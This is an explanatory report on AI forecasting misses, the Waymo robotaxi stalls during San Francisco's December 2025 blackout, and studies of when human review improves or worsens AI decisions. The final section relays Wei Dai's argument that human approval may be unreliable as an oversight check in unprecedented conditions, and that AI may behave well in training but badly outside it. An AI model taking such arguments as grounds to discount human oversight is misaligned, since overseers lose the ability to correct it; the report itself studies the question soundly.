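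OpenAI's October claim covers only half of a problem about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five outside physicists accepted the proof that the theory is mathematically sound. The other half, about the masses of the particles the theory predicts, remains open. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, guesses that its solution is "pretty far off".

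The third claim has the strongest checks. On 20 November, Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. He developed the proof with Claude, and it consists of 17 million lines of Lean code. Nobody fully understands it yet, but specialists certified it on 21 November in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separate programs had checked the logic.

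None of these results has won the prize. Clay considers a solution only after it has been in print for two years and mathematicians generally accept it, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. Clay's president said that the rules come from "a pre-AI era". International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Clay had not decided whether to award the Riemann prize to Alpöge.

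This delay affects how the forecasts will score. Mayland's 2% for 2027 will almost certainly prove right, but he based it on Clay's two-year rule, so its success won't show that he foresaw how quickly AI would advance. His 40% for 2030 and the panel's lower figures can't be scored yet. The low estimates for 2026 were badly misleading for anyone who wanted to know when AI could produce such a proof, whatever Clay decides. Hassabis was off by only a few months, although another company did it first.

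### One run of misses or a faulty method?

Some experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten see no special problem with AI forecasts. Events with a 5% chance happen one time in 20. AI abilities also tend to improve together, so a dozen forecasts that were too low may reflect a single mistake.

A long list of failed forecasts can look much worse than it is when the failures share a cause. Suppose forecasters give a 10% chance to each of 20 advances, and eight of them occur. If the advances were independent and the forecasts were sound, the chance of seeing eight or more would be about one in 2,400. But if all eight depended on one development, such as a better way of training models, a single event with a 10% chance may account for all of them.

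The rival explanation is that the method is at fault. Good forecasters usually start from a base rate and adjust it slightly for the case at hand. This method fails when the process that produced the base rate speeds up. People who reason instead from a general theory, for example that models improve predictably with more computing power, usually forecast worse, but they may do better on AI.

The revenue forecasts fit this explanation most clearly. Many forecasters in the 2025 survey assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, as it had before. The survey had also given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. But even tripling the correct figure, about $6.4 billion, would have produced a forecast of only $19.2 billion. Actual revenue grew almost fivefold, to $30.4 billion.

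The Millennium Problems show the same weakness. If seven problems stood for about a century each and mathematicians solved one, the rate is roughly one solution per 700 problem-years. That implies less than a 1% chance that any of the remaining six would be solved in a given year. But this rate comes from a period when mathematicians worked without capable AI, so it was no longer a reliable guide once machines could do much of the work.

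Still, the evidence doesn't clearly favour those who reason from big ideas. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were slightly less accurate than those who expected them later, though the difference could be chance. Caution also wasn't forecasters' only fault, since they overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores, public concern and growth in computing power.

Both explanations are probably partly right. The misses are too closely linked to count as many independent failures, but the revenue forecasts show a specific error that would recur if the acceleration continued. If forecasters had one unlucky run, they should keep their method and expect future errors in both directions. If the method is at fault, they should give more weight to the possibility that growth rates will change. Raising every AI forecast would be a crude fix, just as a rule of doubling experts'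 forecasts, based on their early COVID-19 errors, would have worked badly for Ebola.

AI advisors may have the same problem. The experts told Astral Codex Ten that instructing an AI forecaster to assume rapid progress doesn't work well. The forecaster raises all its estimates about AI without working out what rapid progress would imply.

### Questions that start with "if"

A decision-maker usually needs to know what will happen if they act. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional forecasts about a year before the parity results became widely known, and found that the systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions.

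The researchers, who are working on a new test, told Astral Codex Ten that they expect this ability to improve gradually and that top superforecasters are probably still better at it.

Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead someone who wants to know what their choice would cause. Suppose the economy has an even chance of being bad before an election. Voters tend to reject the government in bad times, so the opposition wins 80% of the time if the economy is bad and 30% if it is good. After the election, a bad economy has a 90% chance of staying bad and a good one has a 10% chance of turning bad, whoever wins. The chance of a bad economy next year is then about 68% if the opposition wins and 28% if the government does, even though the election result has no effect on the economy.

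A forecaster can fix this by adding the present economy to the conditions. If the economy is bad now, the chance that it will be bad next year is 90% under either party, so the party's apparent effect disappears. With ten such yes-or-no conditions, a forecaster would have to consider 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. That would exhaust a person, but an AI would need only some extra computing. At least one company tries something similar, though nobody has published a study of how well it works. Somebody also has to think of the right conditions, which may be the hardest part when the situation is new.

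Researchers can't rerun an election to check a causal forecast, so the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and replay from there many times to measure the effect. The game could show how much accuracy AI systems lose when they go from ordinary questions to conditional and then causal ones. But its rules are fixed, like those of the ARC-AGI-3 games, so it can't show what happens when the rules change.

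Long-term forecasts are even harder to check because capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to have a record over several years. The Hindustan Times reports that Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks people still have an advantage at that range. His view carries some weight because his employer sells AI forecasting, but it is only an opinion.

For now, people can only compare long-term forecasts with one another. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, asked two AI systems how likely it was that the US rate of respiratory infections such as colds would halve by 2040. They answered 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. The agreement is reassuring only if the three reached their answers independently, but they may all have relied on the same history of failed cold vaccines.

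Alexander also asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. The systems put its probability at 1% and 2.2%. He supports the idea and didn't accept the forecasts, reasoning that such a treaty was unlike the events AI forecasters had predicted well. He may be right, but he admits that he rejected the systems' advice the first time it seriously challenged his views.

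## Remote human help for robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

A robotaxi makes its own decisions, and a person advises it remotely while it waits in traffic. Someone who consults an AI forecaster has the opposite role and can take as long as they like over the answer. On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco led Waymo's driverless taxis to send more requests for advice than staff could answer promptly, and taxis stood still at junctions across the city.

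### How a car gets advice

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, stopping and then taking their turn. Human drivers learn the same rule, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. But a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote assistance agent that it can safely go, and it waits for a reply.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the agents answer specific questions and that the car's software can use or reject their advice. The agents don't drive the cars or watch them continuously. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

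One passenger's experience suggests why a car might need advice. Michele Riva told Bloomberg that his car had coped in a quieter area, even with people crossing the street. It then stopped at a busy junction where the signals were out and pedestrians kept crossing. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) reports that Riva gave up on reaching customer support after about three minutes and walked home.

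### From the power failure to the suspension of service

The outage began at 1:09 p.m., according to the local utility, PG&E. It peaked two hours later, when about 130,000 customers had no power (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). PG&E blamed a fire at a substation.

Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to its state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. The company says they had no notable trouble at dark traffic signals for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for remote help rose far above normal, answers took longer, and some cars stayed at junctions waiting for them. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking its cars or calling them back to depots. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still out.

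The city's records suggest that trouble began before the 5 p.m. surge. According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. and had to move a Waymo car to make room for other crews. Emergency dispatchers started calling Waymo's hotline at about 3 p.m. The surge can't explain these earlier problems, so the overload was probably not the only cause.

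Suspending the service didn't clear the streets at once. The city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m. Mayor Daniel Lurie had begun texting Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. about a car in the way of a fire engine. According to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), the chief executive wrote at 8:24 p.m. that all the locations were clear.

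Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In its filing, the company also counts 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, and in over 96% of them the car then drove on by itself. Waymo had only 829 cars in the area, and some stopped more than once, so accounts of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis mistakenly counted stops as cars. Some stops had causes other than dark signals, such as congestion, so dividing the stops by the crossings wouldn't give a failure rate.

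### Ambulances, fire engines and the hotline

On 2 March 2026, a committee of the city's Board of Supervisors held a hearing on the failure. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports in its summary that stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and obstructed crews responding to two fires, one of them at the substation. Waymo's staff, tow trucks or first responders had to retrieve cars at least 63 times.

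According to SFMTA's filing, dispatchers sent the ambulance at 5:14 p.m., and a stationary Waymo car blocked it on the way. Staff called the hotline at 5:28, and at 5:55 they were still asking when help would come. At the second fire, a car blocked a fire engine on Grant Avenue, although the city had already sent messages asking robotaxi companies to avoid the area.

Dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline that evening, totaling two hours and 36 minutes. One call took 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The hotline was therefore a second queue for human help, and it grew because the first queue had grown. The dispatchers also received about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day.

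SFMTA counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stalled car held up a public transit vehicle for 41 minutes. But the agency says it can't easily separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout.

Human drivers also struggled at the same junctions. Waymo blames the dark signals for most of the gridlock and mentions erratic driving by others. eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* reports that police and fire crews directed traffic by hand at important junctions. The city's filing has no comparable count of delays caused by human drivers, so it can't be used to tell how much better they did. Their one clear advantage was that every car had its own driver, so the number of people deciding when to go grew with the number of cars.

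### How the queue grows

Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies that answered a Senate inquiry disclosed how often remote staff help their cars. The real rate of requests is therefore unknown, but an example with invented numbers can show how a service that works well on ordinary days can fail within minutes.

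Suppose a company has *N* cars, each car makes *k* requests an hour, and an agent needs *m* minutes for each. The average number of agents at work is

*N* × *k* × *m*/60.

If 1,000 cars each make one request an hour and each request takes one minute, they will keep about 17 agents busy on average. If the cars run into trouble independently, more than 25 agents will be needed only about 2% of the time, so 25 would seem to be plenty.

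Now a blackout raises the rate to five requests an hour per car. The cars make 5,000 requests an hour, and the company needs about 83 agents to answer them. Its 25 agents can answer only 1,500, so the backlog grows by 3,500 requests an hour.

The backlog grows more slowly as more cars wait, because a waiting car makes no new requests. It levels off when the cars still driving make only 1,500 requests an hour. At five requests an hour per car, that leaves 300 cars driving and 700 waiting. The backlog comes close to that level within half an hour.

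| Requests per car per hour (invented) | Agents needed | Cars standing still, with 25 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | about 17 |
| 2 | 33 | 250 |
| 3 | 50 | 500 |
| 5 | 83 | 700 |

Problems begin when requests reach 1.5 an hour, only 50% more than on an ordinary day. Below that rate the system shows almost no sign of strain, which may be why a company could run it for years without noticing the limit.

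The 25 agents were enough only because the cars' problems were independent. A blackout affects every car in the area at once, much as a shared error makes two judges wrong on the same cases. A larger fleet staffed to the same standard needs fewer agents per car, but has proportionally less in reserve when something affects all its cars. With 10,000 cars, chance variations largely cancel out, so about 193 agents would give the same 2% risk on ordinary days. That is 16% more than the average need, compared with 50% more for the small fleet.

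Waymo's published figures allow a rough estimate of how many agents were needed. If its cars made all 7,000 crossings between 1:09 and 5:55 p.m. and needed a one-minute confirmation at each, about 24 agents would have been busy on average. Waymo had about 70 on duty two months later. So many of the requests may have come at once, each may have taken much longer than a minute, or many agents may have been busy with cars elsewhere.

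Poor handling of the queue is another possible cause of the delays. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, says that the industry has inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many. He noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents might have had to free particular cars first. A system that treats each car as independent would not account for that order. Smith also wondered whether the blackout had cut the cars' wireless links, but Waymo attributes the delays to the volume of requests.

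The agents may have known exactly what to advise but reached each car too late, so none of this reflects badly on their judgment. Pilots who met a surprise in the simulator, by contrast, sometimes responded wrongly. The blackout therefore isn't evidence of whether people judge a dark junction better than the car does. To settle that, Waymo would have to publish how often agents told a car not to go and whether they were right. If agents almost always confirmed the car's own plan, many of the waits achieved nothing.

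### More staff, more autonomy or one instruction for every car

Hiring more people is the most obvious remedy. In the example, the company would need 83 agents, and about 66 of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Keeping reserves on call would cost less, but Waymo can't recruit reserves during an emergency because its agents must pass driving-record, background and drug checks. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. She and Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, also want companies to meet additional permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size.

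Waymo could instead let its cars decide more for themselves. It says it set up the confirmation checks out of caution in its early days and is now adapting them to its larger fleet. Giving the cars more autonomy would shorten the queue without adding staff, but it would remove a check at the junctions where the cars' decisions are least certain. The cars also run much the same software, so a wrong decision at one dark junction could recur at hundreds of others.

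A safer default would make the queue less harmful, though no shorter. According to Fortune (2025), Koopman says engineers generally program such cars to stop and ask for help when they are unsure. Stopping is usually safe for the passengers, but a car that stops in a traffic lane can hold up an ambulance. Smith thinks the standards should set a minimum for what counts as a safe stop. He argues that a car which pauses in a traffic lane, where a human driver wouldn't, may not deserve the industry's "level 4" label, which is for cars that can reach a safe state without human help. But a car already in a crowded junction may have nowhere to pull over.

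The most promising remedy is to have one person answer the question for all the cars. If someone marks the blackout area on a map and instructs every car there to treat dark signals as four-way stops without requesting help, the example's rate might fall from five requests an hour back to one. Seventeen agents would then be enough, and they would have time for unusual junctions, such as one where a police officer is directing traffic. But a mistaken instruction would also reach every car, and somebody has to notice early that hundreds of separate requests have the same cause. On 20 December, Waymo had nearly four hours between the start of the outage and the surge in requests.

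### What changed in 2026

Waymo mainly chose the last remedy. By the end of January it had set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there would ask for help less often. At the March hearing it also described more training for hotline staff and a system for deciding which problems to handle first.

Waymo was less open about staffing. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the company said it had improved its ability to add staff during major incidents, but couldn't say how many people it had hired. A state law gave robotaxi companies until 1 July 2026 to start connecting first responders to a person within 30 seconds. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who called the hearing, said Waymo needed a much larger workforce in emergencies, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

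Robotaxis still caused traffic jams after the changes. On 4 July 2026, after a fireworks show, a disabled Waymo car stopped at a junction and other robotaxis lined up behind it instead of going around. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) reports that human drivers stuck behind them slowly realised what had happened and overtook them one by one. Waymo blamed extreme congestion. Traffic signals did not cause this jam, so it is little evidence of whether the blackout alert works.

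In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. Waymo had recalled its fleet over the same problem in June, and Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) quotes the recall filing, which lists failure to recognise the construction zone as one possible cause. The order did not concern the blackout, but it shows the opposite weakness, because a car that doesn't recognise an unusual situation has no reason to ask for help, even if enough agents are available.

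The next shared problem was flooding, which left several robotaxis stuck on San Francisco streets during a storm. Waymo paused its service there, according to Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. With more storms forecast for Thanksgiving week, the company announced a pause in advance, starting on 23 November, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Pausing in advance takes a single human decision for the whole fleet, but passengers lose the service even if the cars would have coped.

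## Whether adding a human to an AI makes decisions more reliable

The San Francisco blackout couldn't show whether the remote agents' advice was any good. Experiments can measure the value of human help directly by testing a person alone, an AI alone and the two together on the same cases. But most of these experiments use familiar cases, and in a new situation the person may do as badly as the AI.

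### Teams compared with the better partner

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, a person and an AI together did worse than whichever of them was better alone. The difference in Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two average scores by the typical spread of the scores, was −0.23 (95% interval −0.39 to −0.07), a small loss by the usual convention. The teams did much better than people working alone (*g* = 0.64), so the advice usually helped the person who received it.

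The average combines two opposite results. Teams of a person and an AI did better than either alone when the person was better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to follow the AI.

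One set of experiments shows the contrast well, because the design and the AI's accuracy stayed the same while the task changed.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Comparing a team with its better partner is a hard test because it assumes somebody knows which partner is better. Over these two tasks, always following the AI would have averaged 73% and always following the person 68%, while the teams averaged 79.5%. Vaccaro and colleagues picked these tasks to illustrate a contrast, so the average proves little about other tasks. But in an unprecedented situation nobody has a record that shows whom to follow, so a team that is second best at every task might be a reasonable choice. Even in ordinary work, many organisations struggle to tell whether people, AI or both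 would do best because they overestimate the systems they already have, according to Vaccaro in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*.

The results also depended on the type of task. Teams lost accuracy when they chose among fixed options (*g* = −0.27), but may have gained when they created something, such as text or an image (*g* = 0.19, interval −0.09 to 0.48). Deciding what to do in a crisis mostly means choosing among fixed options.

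These experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so none of them tested the models of 2025 or 2026. If AI has since overtaken people at more tasks, the pattern implies that adding a person lowers accuracy more often now. But newer models can also answer questions and discuss a case, which most of the older systems could not, so how much accuracy is lost may also have changed.

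### Learning when to trust the AI

People in most of these experiments had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the 74 papers behind the pooled results. In the typical study, people judged about 30 cases in one session, without practice, and never found out which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included conditions with this feedback.

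Human-AI teams tended to do worse than the better partner alone when they had no feedback (*g* = −0.17) and slightly better when they had it (*g* = 0.12). The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers (*g* = −0.31 without feedback and 0.30 with it). A plausible reason is that an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and people need to see that some answers are wrong before they learn to check them.

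The evidence for this is thin. The gain of 0.30 is based on 24 results, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.48. No study randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so the gain may instead come from easier tasks or better explanations in the studies with feedback. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis accounting for each of 12 other study features, and the direction of the effect stayed the same, but they also call for proper experiments.

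Even if feedback works, people usually don't get it in an unprecedented situation. A doctor facing a new disease may wait weeks to learn whether overruling the AI was right. Practice on familiar cases could even make decisions worse, because someone who has watched an AI get 95 out of 100 cases right may keep trusting it after its accuracy has fallen to 60%.

### How often both are wrong

The earlier formula for how often a person and a machine are both wrong assumed that they had the same error rate. If the person's error rate is *p*_H, the AI's is *p*_A and their errors have correlation *r*, the chance becomes

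*p*_H × *p*_A + *r* × √(*p*_H(1 − *p*_H) × *p*_A(1 − *p*_A)).

Suppose the person is wrong on 30% of cases and the AI on 20%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 6% of cases, so a referee who always picked the right answer when either of them had it would cut the AI's error rate from 20% to 6%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on about 15% of cases, and even this referee could remove only about a quarter of the AI's errors.

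A higher correlation between the person's errors and the AI's also makes disagreement a worse reason to overrule the AI. On yes-or-no questions, the two disagree on 38% of cases when their errors are unrelated, and the AI is right in 63% of those disagreements. At a correlation of 0.5, they disagree on 20% of cases, and the AI is right in about 75% of them. A person who overruled the AI at every disagreement would always end up with their own answer, and would be wrong 30% of the time.

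By the same formula, if the human and AI errors in the table above had been unrelated, a perfect referee would have reached 88% on hotel reviews and 95% on birds. The bird team came fairly close with 90%. The hotel team got only 69%, so the people on it probably had some of the right answers but didn't know when to use them.

### What overrides gain and lose

In practice the referee is usually the person. Let *p* be the AI's error rate. The person overrides a share *f* of its right answers and a share *h* of its wrong ones, and a replacement for a wrong answer is right with probability *c*. The accuracy with overrides is then

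(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) + *p* × *h* × *c*.

The first part counts the right answers that the person leaves alone, and the second counts the wrong answers that the person corrects. The table applies this to three invented situations.

| Situation | AI alone | *f* | *h* | *c* | With overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar to both | 95% | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 92% |
| New to the AI only | 60% | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 73% |
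| New to both | 60% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 48% |

In 1,000 familiar cases, the person rejects about 48 of the AI's right answers and corrects 20 wrong ones. The person catches half the AI's mistakes and rejects only one right answer in 20, but the AI makes so few mistakes that the wrong rejections outnumber the corrections. When the cases are beyond the AI's competence but not the person's, the same person rejects 30 right answers and corrects 160 wrong ones. Meehl's broken-leg case is an example of such a case.

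In the last row, the situation is new to the person as well. *f* and *h* are equal, so the person rejects right and wrong answers at the same rate, and half of the attempted corrections fail. The person spoils 180 answers and corrects 60.

Overrides raise accuracy only if *p* × *h* × *c* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *f*. For the person in the first two rows, this is true once the AI is wrong on more than 11% of cases, but for the person in the last row, the AI must be wrong on more than two-thirds. The argument that humans should take over when an AI becomes unreliable therefore holds only if the human has not become unreliable too.

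Often nobody can tell a new case from a familiar one in advance, so the person has to review everything. In the example, review lowers accuracy by 2.75 percentage points on familiar cases and raises it by 13 points on cases that are new to the AI but not to the person. Reviewing everything is therefore worthwhile if more than about 17% of cases are new to the AI only, or a smaller share if mistakes on those cases do more harm. If the new cases are also new to the person, reviewing everything is never worthwhile.

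### People and classifiers on unfamiliar cases

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, argued that earlier experiments unfairly favored the AI. Researchers usually split one dataset at random, train the AI on one part and test both people and the AI on the other, so the test cases closely resemble the training cases. Liu and colleagues expected people to contribute more on cases unlike the training data, so they tested both kinds.

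Two of their tasks were to predict from court data how defendants would behave, such as whether they would break the terms of release before trial. A third task was to guess a person's profession from a short biography. The researchers made cases unfamiliar to the AI by, for example, training it on older defendants and testing it on younger ones. They recruited 1,296 online workers for each task, who each judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. The table shows how people and AI did on their own.

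| Task | Person, familiar | AI, familiar | Person, unfamiliar | AI, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants (ICPSR data) | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Defendants (COMPAS data) | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Professions | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

The AI lost accuracy on every task, as expected. But people also lost about five points on both sets of defendants, although nobody had trained them only on older defendants. These cases may have been harder for anyone. On the ICPSR data, people matched the AI only because both had fallen to little better than chance.

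On familiar cases, people with AI help did significantly worse than the AI alone in all three tasks. On unfamiliar cases the gap shrank, but no human-AI team did significantly better than the AI alone. Some teams did slightly better than it in the task about defendants, though the differences could be chance, and all of them still did worse in the task about professions.

On the ICPSR data, people rejected the AI's wrong predictions more often when the defendants were unfamiliar, so *h* rose. In most conditions they also rejected its right predictions more often, so *f* rose too. On a yes-or-no question *c* is 1, because if the AI's answer is wrong, the other one must be right. To match the accuracy of an AI that is right 55% of the time, a person has to reject its wrong predictions at about 1.2 times the rate they reject its right ones. With an AI that is right 68% of the time, the ratio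 has to be about 2.2. So the unfamiliar cases made it easier for people to improve on the AI mainly because the AI was less accurate on them.

Liu and colleagues also let some participants change a defendant's details and see how the prediction changed. Participants liked this and found the AI more useful, but they were no more accurate. On the COMPAS data, participants who could do this were more likely to name race and sex among the features that most influenced them.

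The AI systems here were simple classifiers, and the workers were not judges or probation officers, so the experiment is weak evidence about how an expert would perform with a modern language model. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that people automatically do better when a case is unlike the training data.

### Shared errors when the advisor is untested

An AI's accuracy in a new situation is usually unknown, which affects when its advice is safe to use. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) studies a person who knows how good their own judgment is but has only a rough idea of how good the AI's is. If the person knew exactly how the AI's advice was related to the truth, any new information in the advice would help. Without that knowledge, the person wants a rule for using the advice that works better than ignoring it for every level of AI accuracy they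 consider possible.

Such a rule exists if the AI's errors are unrelated or opposite to the person's and its advice has at least some minimum relationship with the truth. The person starts from their own estimate and moves it a little for whatever in the AI's advice their own view did not predict. If the two share errors, the rule exists only when

*γ* < *δ* × *s*,

where *γ* is the largest plausible covariance between their errors, *δ* is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's advice and the truth, and *s* is the share of the variation in the person's judgments that is error. Suppose *δ* is 0.5. If 40% of the variation in the person's judgments is error, the shared part must be below 0.2. For a better judge, with only 10% error, it must be below 0.05. Expert advice-takers thus have less to gain from an untested AI, and shared errors can wipe out the gain sooner.

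Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation between people's errors and GPT-5's. It was 0.963 on questions from ForecastBench, the forecasting test, and 0.216 on predictions of the results of 43 survey experiments in social science. The first figure probably overstates how far people and the model share mistakes. An error here is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose two forecasters know nothing, and each independently picks a probability near 50%, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Their errors are both near −0.5 when an event happens and near 0.5 when it doesn't. If half the events happen, the correlation between their errors is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.01), or about 0.96, although they share no reasoning.

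The human forecasts in this sample were also strangely bad. Their average squared error was 0.514, while answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would score 0.25. The overlap on the survey experiments is therefore more reliable evidence, and it suggests that people and GPT-5 shared errors only modestly.

The researchers also tried to make the model err differently by telling it to take a contrarian line. This lowered the correlation to 0.498 on ForecastBench and to −0.338 on the survey experiments. No other prompt produced a negative correlation, but the combined forecasts improved only slightly. The instruction also made GPT-5 itself less accurate on the survey experiments.

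How often people and machines make the same mistakes can change as cases become stranger. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, compared people and image-recognition models on pictures of ordinary objects increasingly distorted by blur, noise and other effects. They ranked the distortions by how much each reduced people's accuracy, then checked whether people and models misidentified the same pictures.

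On mildly distorted pictures, convolutional networks, an older type of vision model, shared more errors with people than vision transformers did. On badly distorted pictures, vision transformers shared more, and with some distortions the convolutional networks' overlap with people fell almost to zero. A company that measured *r* on slightly unusual cases could therefore badly misjudge it for very unusual ones. The overlap doesn't always rise with novelty, though one might fear that it would when a person and a model have learned from the same material.

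Xu and colleagues regard human-like errors as a good sign because people can predict and understand them, but such errors are a drawback for someone who wants a check on human judgment. Two people shared more errors than a person and almost any model did, so a model might give a better second opinion than an equally accurate person. But a model that guesses at random also makes independent errors, so low overlap is useful only if both judges do better than chance.

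### Merchants and pricing algorithms

Businesses have let people override algorithms for years, partly to catch obvious mistakes. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention a textbook that algorithms priced at $23 million while tracking competitors' prices. In another case, thousands of products went on sale for a penny, which cost some small vendors up to £100,000. A shop assistant would have noticed either mistake at once. A human check catches nearly all such errors (*h* is close to 1) and raises almost no false alarms (*f* is close to 0). But a simple price limit would also have caught these mistakes, and in a truly new situation a wrong answer may look sensible.

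Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, tested how merchants' overrides of a data-driven tool affected profitability at a car parts retailer. The retailer allowed overrides because its merchants might know things that were not in the data. Overall, the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

The result depended on the product's age. Merchants lowered profits on mature and declining products, but raised them on products whose sales were still growing. This fits the override formula. The tool can learn from years of sales of a mature product, so its error rate should be low, and most overrides would replace a good answer. A growing product has a shorter sales history, which may be a poor guide to next year. A merchant might know, for instance, that a popular car is reaching the age at which a certain part wears out.

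On this evidence, the retailer would have done better to allow overrides only for growing products. But the merchants had presumably seen many earlier parts go through the same stage, so these products were not unprecedented for them. They resemble the second row of the override table, which covers cases that are new to the machine but of a kind the person knows. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if the market changed in a way no merchant had seen.

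### When the trading floor closed

March 2020 was closer to an unprecedented situation. Algorithms did most of the trading on the New York Stock Exchange, but human traders still worked on its floor until the exchange closed it on 23 March because of COVID-19. *Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch, 2025) uses the closure to measure what the floor traders had contributed.

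The researchers compared the change in the affected stocks with the change in a control group of other stocks. Prices were swinging wildly everywhere that month, so comparing the exchange before and after the closure would have mixed the effect of the missing traders with that of the panic. If, to use invented numbers, pricing errors rose by 34% in the affected stocks and by 30% in the control group, only the extra four percentage points would count as an effect of the closure.

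Without the floor, the affected stocks had larger pricing errors and wider spreads, the gap between the prices at which people can buy and sell. The University at Buffalo (2023) puts the increase in pricing errors at 2% to 6%. In the same source, Dominik Roesch, one of the researchers, says the floor helped because people there passed on information that electronic trading could not carry, and because clients could give brokers some freedom in how to buy and sell for them. The exchange later reopened the floor in two partial steps. The researchers compared these steps to look for the cause and concluded that meeting in person helped valuable information spread.

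People still helped run the market during the closure. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange's Trading Floor* (2020), the closure shut out only the floor brokers, while the firms responsible for keeping trade in each stock orderly carried on remotely. The people who remained may have prevented a larger effect, or the brokers may have mattered more than most people in the market.

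The floor brokers also had a different job from the reviewers in most experiments, who approved or rejected an algorithm's proposals. The brokers brought in information that the algorithms lacked. In the venture tournament, by contrast, people saw the same summaries as the models, and adding the best investor's ranking to Gemini's lowered its accuracy. This suggests that a person helps an AI more by supplying new facts than by giving a second judgment of the same facts. Someone on the spot in a new situation may have such facts even without knowing what to do about them.

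### Wei Dai's argument about untested people

AI safety researchers often worry that a system will behave well in the conditions it was trained in and badly outside them. The computer scientist Wei Dai argues that the same applies to people. Human judgment and values developed in a limited range of circumstances, and nobody has tested them in the conditions that advanced technology could create. If so, a design that relies on a person approving each step for its safety may fail in those conditions, because the person's approval may be unreliable.

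Researchers can measure *f*, *h* and *c* in the override formula only on cases they already have. If all three get worse in a new situation, the result may be the 48% in the last row of the table rather than the 73% above it. The experiment with defendants gives this some support, since people's own accuracy fell on the unfamiliar cases.

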